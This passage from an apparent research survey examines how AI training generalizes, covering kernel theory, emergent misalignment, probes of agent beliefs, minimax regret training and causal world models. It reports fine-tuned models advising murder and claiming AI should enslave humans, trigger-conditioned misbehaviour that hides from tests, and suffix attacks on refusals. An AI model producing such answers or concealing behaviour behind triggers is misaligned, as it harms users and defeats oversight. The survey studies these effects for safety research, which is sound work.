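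Their Theorem 5.5 shows that fine-tuning has both properties in very wide models, provided that the task is "natural" for the pretrained model. A task is natural if, with a suitable prompt, the model's error on it goes to zero as the model's width grows, before any fine-tuning. For example, to classify film reviews, one can add an unfinished sentence such as "It was" to each review and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". A model that already does this well needs only a small adjustment, so its weights stay close to where they started.

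The team tested this on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, using 16 or 64 training examples per label. On 12 tasks, kernel regression consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning, and on eight of these the fine-tuning also showed kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per label, the kernel classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. When sorting questions by type, its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. The prompt for that task was a single colon, which gave the model little information about the task.

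These results support the kernel view, though the tests were lenient. Malladi and colleagues counted outputs as linear if the linear approximation recovered half the improvement from fine-tuning. They also tested each model only on the task it had trained on, so the results don't show whether the kernel predicts how fine-tuning changes answers on other tasks.

Later work has the same gap. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) make the kernel description more accurate by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. They prove a bound on how far the model's outputs can differ from those of its linear approximation, but the bound grows with training time and covers only the training inputs. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning, without a strong penalty, isn't always close to linear.

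*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a weaker but perhaps more realistic regularity. A language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning, but its directions remain stable, as if training mostly amplified features the model already had. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on a similar assumption. It derives that the change in alignment depends on how far the training examples lie along the difference between aligned and misaligned answers, and that the kernel determines how much each example affects the others.

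A fixed kernel could explain how narrow training affects distant topics. Suppose there are 6,000 training examples, each with a gradient of length 1. Each gradient has a component of 0.1 along a direction that all the examples share, and the rest of it is perpendicular to every other gradient. If the gradient for a question on an unrelated topic has a component of 0.5 along the shared direction, its similarity to any single example is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which looks negligible.

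But training follows the average of the 6,000 gradients. The individual parts almost cancel out in the average, while the shared part keeps its full size of 0.1. The first step therefore changes the output for the unrelated question in proportion to 0.05, and the output for a training example in proportion to 0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.99/6,000, or about 0.010. The unrelated answer changes about five times as much as the training answers. Whether this happens in a real model depends on whether such a shared direction exists before fine-tuning.

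### Narrow training that changes distant answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case of such spread in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. These answers included advice to hire a killer, given to someone who was tired of their husband, and claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

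In the control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The code in the answers was identical and only the reason for writing it differed, so a measure of distance between the code samples could not have predicted the different results. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the answers affects how far the effects of training spread.

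A model's answers also depend on the surface form of the prompt, though. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers. The training answers came from a model instructed to be evil, and often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The more closely a question's format resembled the training data, the more often the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in a Python template also raised their rate of misaligned answers. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word, so a test without the trigger would not reveal the misbehavior.

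Several studies connect these changes to directions in activation space. According to the review by Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting "persona vectors" changes how misaligned a model's answers are, and removing a single "misalignment direction" reduces the misbehaviour. Another group found features that become stronger when a model trains on insecure code, including a "toxic persona" feature that then becomes active on questions unrelated to programming. This roughly matches the shared direction in the numerical example, but most of the evidence comes from models that researchers had already fine-tuned.

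Emergent misalignment doesn't fit the definitions of goal misgeneralization very well. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that gives harmful answers to 20% of questions and ordinary ones to the rest is not consistently pursuing harm, so it probably fails the third condition of Shah and colleagues, which requires behaviour consistent with some other goal. Emergent misalignment is still relevant here because fine-tuning changed what people would call the model's values in situations far from the training data.

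### How stable the effect is

Training on insecure code does not always produce the 20% rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with downloadable weights separately on 13 datasets. They tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, excluding items from the same domain as the training data. The insecure-code models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions, but their scores for discrimination had risen by 0.18.

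These scores measure the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the room for increase. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that was deceptive in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 71% afterwards would score about 0.42. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of this range may have ordinary causes. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, and the fine-tuning method could adjust attention in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers.

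Two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can also misbehave in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original questions, the median gap in the behaviour on which they differed most was 0.28. Repeated measurements of one model would produce a gap of only about 0.07. So predicting a model's overall rate would not show whether it had become more deceptive or more sycophantic. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so they can't say how much of the variation is due to chance in training.

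*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after training on just a few good examples. Most of this recovery, which had looked like a fact about the models' values, came from a superficial property of the data, a difference in answer length between the two datasets. When the researchers made the lengths similar and kept the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

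### Whether gradients predict the spread

If fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel, we should be able to predict emergent misalignment from gradients in the original model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly. They used the last four blocks of the network to compute a compressed gradient for each of the 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and for harmful answers that fine-tuned models had given to questions unrelated to code. They then scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers.

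The table shows how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one. A value of 0.5 means the gradients did not separate the two kinds of code at all.

| Model used for the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

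For Mistral, the gradients after fine-tuning link insecure code to harmful answers quite well. But a developer who wants to predict the effect of fine-tuning has only the original model. Taken literally, that model's kernel implies that secure code should promote these harmful answers slightly more than insecure code does. Its value of 0.431 is a real difference from 0.5, because with 6,000 examples of each kind, sampling error would be only about 0.005.

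A constant kernel would give about the same value before and after fine-tuning, so the change from 0.431 to 0.865 is good evidence that the relevant features changed during training. It isn't conclusive, because the method ignores the earlier layers and discards much of each gradient. The original Qwen model also showed a small link in the right direction, and small links can add up over thousands of examples. Still, the kernel view did badly in the case where it would be most useful for predicting a model's values.

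One likely reason is that writing insecure code is not a natural task in Malladi and colleagues' sense. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning, so the training had to reverse an existing tendency rather than refine it. The same will often be true when developers train a model specifically to change its values.

Gradients in an unmodified model did better at a more direct task, predicting which fine-tuning examples would weaken a model's refusals. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores, fine-tuned three other models on the rest, and attacked them with harmful requests followed by strings of characters chosen to overcome refusals. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on a larger Qwen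 model, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. The rates fell from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the examples that a language model judged least safe made little difference.

Gradient similarity can pick out training data that weaken a model's refusals, even when the data look harmless. But refusing harmful requests is different from having good values in general. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse explicit harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests don't show the same broad misalignment.

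Activations may predict more than gradients do. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and evaluation prompts in partly overlapping directions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads further when it starts from tasks the model had already learned well. These results suggest that what a model learned earlier affects where new behaviour spreads, even if a fixed kernel doesn't capture that effect.

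### Alignment training that carries over

Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. In experiments with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

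Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's scores on that test but not in separate audits of its behaviour. Training on advice to other people, which puts the model in a different role, had a wider effect. This is hard to reconcile with any prediction based on distance, because the training examples closest to the test had the narrowest effect. A plausible explanation is that a model can do well on cases like the test by learning what to do in that kind of scenario, whereas giving good advice requires reasons that also apply elsewhere.

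The success may not be typical. Lindsey (December 2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some writers on AI alignment expect this difficulty, arguing that skills recover from flaws in training more easily than values do because feedback from the world corrects mistakes. An agent that miscalculates a logarithm can look for the error when its program fails. If training has given it a slight preference for flattery, nothing in its surroundings shows it that this is an error, and it has no reason to remove the preference unless it already wants to. The argument explains why a wrong goal might persist alongside intact skills, but not why fine-tuning on insecure code affects behavior on so many other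 topics when much deliberate character training does not. No theorem about distant inputs explains that either.

### Truth probes and rewording

If we can't predict a model's behaviour in new situations from its training, we might try to read its beliefs and goals from its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the activations. However, a probe is also a learned function, so we have the same problem predicting how it will behave in new situations.

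Suppose we train a probe for truth on sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". In every true sentence, the city and country names also often occur together, so the probe could learn either property and score perfectly. "Paris is not in Spain" is true, but its names occur together less often, so a probe that learned truth and one that learned co-occurrence would give opposite answers. More sentences of the original kind would not show which property the probe learned, just as more levels with the coin at the wall would not show which goal the CoinRun agent learned. Training on sentences with and without "not" would separate these two properties, but other properties might still coincide with truth.

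A probe that works under one rewording may therefore fail under another. To rely on it for a deployed agent, we would need to know that whatever the probe learned still matches the truth in the new situations.

### Goals and beliefs in language agents

Two studies use both probes and behaviour to examine GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes, where each square is one token and the prompt tells the model where to go. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed these mazes, and swapped the start and the goal. These changes alter much of the text but not the difficulty of the task, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance.

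Adding a useless key had a larger effect than a rotation, even though the key changes only one token and a rotation moves most of them. The researchers built mazes with two equally short routes to the goal and put a key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and in 76% without it.

Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, which encoded it non-linearly. A theorem or steering method that assumes one direction per feature would therefore miss part of the map. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map, which makes it more likely that the model uses this information.

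Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined that last step more closely in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They recorded 3,194 decisions in a 9×9 maze with a locked door and a key. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers trained separate probes on activations from before and after the reasoning, and tested them on situations the probes had not seen in training.

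| What the probe had to identify | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's square to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The information is hardest to read just before the model acts, which is when someone monitoring the agent would most want it. The model may no longer need a precise position once it has chosen a move.

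Okcu and colleagues then measured how well the model's moves fit its apparent beliefs. They inferred from its choices how much it values each situation, and defined the belief-action gap as the expected value it loses by not taking the best move, given the probe's estimate of its position. For example, suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in square A and 20% that it is in square B. Going up leads to a situation worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and going left leads to one worth 0 from A and 1 from B. Going up has an expected value of 0.8 and going left 0.2, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.6.

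On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The model's moves became more consistent with its apparent beliefs, even though those beliefs became harder to read. In a few cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures happen because the model doesn't act on information it has.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Some of the apparent failure to act on beliefs before reasoning may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

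The experiments that changed the model's computation are more informative. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with text from another decision, its move followed that text. Editing its activations during reasoning gave much less control over the move, even where probes could read the information well. So a feature can be easy to decode but have little influence on what the agent does.

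The model writes hundreds of tokens before it acts, and each one becomes part of its next input. The researchers made the model choose a move immediately at intermediate points in its reasoning. Its choice changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. To predict the model's action, a theorem would have to cover all the text the model might write before acting.

Neither study identifies a goal that the model has independently of its prompt. The prompt states where to go, so a representation of the goal's position may reflect only those instructions. We would learn more from a model whose behaviour departs from its instructions across many situations. Researchers could check whether a feature predicts where such a model goes, and whether changing that feature changes the model's destination without changing its representation of the maze.

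## Guarantees stated over situations and hidden causes

A theorem can also start from the levels an agent might face, or the hidden variables that produce its observations, instead of raw input values. Some of these theorems do constrain an agent's goal, but they require knowledge about situations that isn't in the raw inputs.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, considers a set of levels, an intended reward and a proxy reward. A policy's return in a level is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. The paper defines two kinds of level:

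- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best intended return.

A CoinRun level with the coin at the wall is roughly non-distinguishing, and one where the agent can run past the coin is distinguishing. The phrase "some policy" appears in the second definition because an agent on its way to the wall might hit the coin by luck. Training in non-distinguishing levels never penalizes a policy for pursuing the proxy optimally.

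In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return on the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and loses more than βC of the intended return there.

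The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses on average at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment.

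The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that training will produce it. In the original CoinRun experiment α was 0, so the condition holds even for perfect training (ε = 0), as expected from observational equivalence. If α is larger than ε, the theorem no longer applies, but by the same argument a policy can still pursue the proxy in any group of distinguishing levels whose total training probability is at most ε. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, that could be two fifths of the distinguishing levels, and deployment might consist mainly of those levels.

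### Training against the worst case

A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return there. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses levels to maximize this regret, and the policy is trained to minimize it. If the policy runs past moved coins, the adversary will keep choosing levels where the coin has moved, because the policy's regret is high there.

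Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment. The proof is short:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in all of them. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.
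3. The deployment levels are one such mixture.

With ε = 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.02 in deployment, compared with a possible loss of more than 0.45 under ordinary training. The bound does not depend on α, β, C or the proxy, so the designers don't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn.

Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal on every mixture of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum. The theorem therefore nearly restates what we want, and the difficulty shifts from generalization to searching for the levels where the agent does worst. If the adversary only gets within η of the highest regret, the permitted loss grows to ε + η.

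An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose unsolvable levels, but one that minimizes return does. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing return on mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. No policy can earn anything in an unsolvable level, so its regret is zero and the agent learns nothing from it.

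### What the minimax guarantee requires

Neither theorem is stated in terms of pixel values, distances, layers or activation functions, and both would apply equally to a policy stored as a lookup table, provided their other conditions hold.

The guarantee covers only levels in the set from which the adversary can choose, however often each one occurs in deployment. If no level in the set has a coin on a floating platform, the guarantee doesn't apply to what the agent does in such a level. The set also has to cover variation in how levels look, because a policy with low regret on every level with a forest backdrop could still fail on one with a desert backdrop.

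The reward also has to be correct throughout this set. That is easy in CoinRun but much harder for an agent that gives advice or manages a company, since people would have to judge its conduct in the situations they find most unusual. No correct reward exists yet for goals that Armstrong considers undefined in new circumstances.

The guarantee becomes weaker if the agent can't see everything about its level. Suppose that in some levels the coin is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. Choosing at random minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then 0.5. A policy that also runs past each visible coin with probability 0.5 has the same worst-case regret, so minimax training doesn't penalize the skipped coins. If all coins are visible in deployment, the guarantee still permits a loss of 0.5 + ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined rule could address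 this by continuing to reduce regret in other levels once the worst case can't improve.

### Experiments in three gridworlds

The team tested both approaches in 13×13 mazes. In one task, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and touching the cheese or the dish ends the run. The last task has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and the team also trained with 0% and 100%.

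Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mixture. The two regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and replayed them often. PLR⊥ could only replay levels it had already drawn, while ACCEL also made edited copies. Both methods need the best possible return in a level to estimate regret, and for this the researchers used either the highest return the agent had earned there or an exact value from a search of the maze.

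Ordinary training misgeneralized unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mixture in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when these levels made up 1% of the mixture. ACCEL with exact values performed well in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In the dish task, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

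The regret-based methods failed in several ways:

- With no distinguishing levels in the mixture, PLR⊥ had none to find. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments moved walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so they created none either. A version that could move the cheese succeeded even from a share of zero.
- In the key task, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best return from experience. The agent rarely earns a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimated regret was too low in exactly the levels that mattered.
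- Some trained agents had blind spots, which were particular cheese positions where they still did badly.

The dish experiment also shows that raw inputs can affect a result even when the theorem behind it ignores them. The agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers repeated the dish's position in six of them to make the dish easier to learn. With only one such grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but hardly affected the regret-based methods. This agrees with both theorems. As with the colour channels, the encoding matters when training leaves several goals open, and successful minimax training leaves much less open.

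### Recovering hidden variables

Another approach is to recover the variables that generate the observations. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study how to predict the effects of actions outside the range of the training data. They assume that an action A influences hidden variables Z, which produce both the observation X and the outcome Y:

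Z = M·A + V

X = g(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

M is an unknown matrix, g and ℓ are unknown functions that may be nonlinear, and V and U are noise that doesn't depend on the action.

Suppose there is one hidden variable, Z = A + V, and the outcome is Y = Z², where A is the action and V has a standard normal distribution. The training actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average outcome of action a is a² + 1. A ReLU network that learned this curve from A alone and continued in a straight line from a = 1 would predict 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 for a = 3, but the correct average is 10. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the average outcomes of the training actions don't determine those of other actions, because two models can agree on all the training actions and disagree elsewhere.

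The hidden variable makes the prediction possible. Although A never exceeds 1 in training, the noise sometimes carries Z to 3 and beyond, so the data do show what ℓ does there. The method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder that compresses X into a few numbers from which a decoder can rebuild it, with a penalty unless the average of these numbers changes linearly with A.
2. Fit the linear relation between A and the encoded numbers. What remains after subtracting it stands in for the noise V.
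3. Fit the outcome as a function of the encoded numbers plus a separate function of the remainder. The second function accounts for hidden factors that affect both V and U.
4. For a new action, use the linear relation to predict the encoded numbers, add each observed remainder in turn, and average the predicted outcomes.

Theorem 6 of Saengkyongam and colleagues shows that, under some smoothness conditions, an encoder that loses no information and satisfies the linear constraint recovers Z up to stretching, rotating and shifting. Theorem 4 shows that recovering Z to this extent is enough to predict the effect of any action.

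The guarantee for "any action" assumes unlimited data. In the example, only about 42 in 10,000 training cases have Z above 3, and about one in 37 million has Z above 6, so a prediction for a = 6 would be guesswork in practice. The paper's tests used simulated data with up to ten hidden variables. With training actions between −1 and 1 and test actions between −3 and −1, the method had much lower errors than direct regression and did about as well as a version given the true hidden variables.

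The method extrapolates in A by staying within the range that training covered in Z, much as the periodic features did for the sine. It assumes that the noise can move Z to every possible value. If Z includes the positions of the coin and the wall, every combination of the two has to be possible in training. The CoinRun training levels violate this assumption, and levels that satisfied it would already include coins away from the wall. Even then, the method would only predict what an action causes, not which outcome an agent wants.

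### Agents that must have learned the causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, work in the opposite direction, asking what an agent that already copes with many shifts must have learned. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on causally related variables. Someone may change any of these variables, for example by fixing or shifting its value, and the agent knows what has changed. If the agent chooses optimally under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its choices almost always determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility.

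For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a machine will run hot or cool, and we want to know the probability p that it runs hot when a valve is shut. We tell the agent that the valve is shut with probability q, and that otherwise someone forces the machine to stay cool. The probability of "hot" is then q·p, so an optimal agent changes its guess from "cool" to "hot" when q·p passes 0.5. If it changes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. By repeating this with the valve open, we can learn whether the valve makes a difference.

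The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it could change its guess at any q between 0.594 and 0.656, and we would infer a p between 0.76 and 0.84. Theorem 2 of Richens and Everitt shows that for small regrets this kind of error grows in proportion to the regret. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for the general case, which is that an agent that reliably controls an outcome must know its causes, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

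Later work relaxes the assumptions. Richens and Everitt leave out decisions that affect the environment, which Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, include. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with changes in the task. Their agent receives a goal made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

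√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105. It shrinks as the goals get longer, but an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals need not have learned these probabilities at all. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees for individual transitions when an agent is competent at only some tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to those conditions.

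### Knowing the causes and caring about the right one

An agent can have a perfect causal model and the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function and exclude changes to it. They also prove that a causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. With a complete model of CoinRun, an agent could plan equally well to reach the coin, reach the wall or avoid the coin.

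Their theorem also covers only what influences the agent's utility. An agent that robustly reached the right-hand end of every level would have to know about obstacles and enemies, but it would not have to know about the coin. This fits Trinh and colleagues' suggestion that the CoinRun agent's features may not represent the coin.

The result for agents that receive their goals as input has the same limitation. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so we must already know the goal to use it.

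Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well we can predict an agent's choices from its behaviour alone. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training and maximizes its expected utility. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In deployment, another drug holds every patient's blood pressure at a value that 40% of patients had in training. Two causal models fit all the training data equally well, but one implies that B would help 80% of the new patients and A 20%, while the other implies that B would help 40% and A 80%. We can't tell which model the AI has learned, so we can't predict its choice.

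The prediction becomes possible when the new situation was common in training. Suppose that 90% of training patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and that among those patients B helped 80% and A helped 30%. The data don't show what would happen to the other 10% if their blood pressure changed. In the worst case for B, all of them would recover with A and none with B. B's advantage would still be 0.72 − 0.27 − 0.10 = 0.35, so the AI will not choose A. If only half the training patients had that blood pressure, the same calculation gives 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.25, and we can't rule out either treatment. If the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, but not how, Theorem 3 of Bellot and colleagues shows that we can't rule out any choice.

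These calculations assume that we know the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own notion of health. Without any assumption about how this notion relates to the intended one, we can infer nothing about the AI's choices elsewhere from its behaviour in training. We can infer something if we assume that the AI counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the intended measure does. In the main example, the lowest possible advantage of B over A, by the AI's own measure, is then −0.64. It was −0.4 when we knew the utility, and it would be −1, the lowest conceivable value, without the 90% assumption.

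Even complete agreement in training wouldn't help with CoinRun, because the bound depends on how often the new situation occurred in training, and the coin was never away from the wall.

### Comparison with the input-space theorems

The conditions for these guarantees are harder to check than those for many input-space theorems. An engineer can see from a network's architecture whether it uses ReLU units or a layer-norm step, although whether it trains in the kernel regime is a matter of approximation. There is no similar way to confirm that a simulator contains every situation an agent will meet, or that the noise in a dataset can move the hidden variables to every possible value. Testing can expose a violation, for example when a deployed agent meets a level that the simulator can't produce, but by then the agent is already acting without a guarantee.

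| Result | Assumed known | Shift covered | Constrains a goal? | Conditions checkable on a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-space theorems | Architecture, and often the loss and training regime | Changes in raw input values, whatever they mean | Not by themselves, but a planner that maximizes the output can turn its errors into a wrong goal | Architecture yes, kernel regime only approximately |
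| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, minimax regret | All possible levels and the correct reward in each | Any change in how often these levels occur | Yes, the policy is nearly optimal for the intended reward | In a simulator partly, in an open environment hardly |
| Saengkyongam and colleagues, hidden variables | A linear effect of actions on hidden variables, and noise that reaches every value | Actions outside the training range | No, it predicts outcomes | Partly within the training range, not beyond it |
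| Richens and Everitt, causal models | The agent's utility, and its low regret under every local change | Known changes to any variable in the environment | No, it takes the goal as given | Only by testing the agent under a very large set of changes |
| Bellot and colleagues, prediction from behaviour | The agent's utility or its relation to the intended one, and correct predictions in training | Specified changes to variables | No, it predicts choices from an assumed goal | Observed frequencies yes, the agent's utility no |
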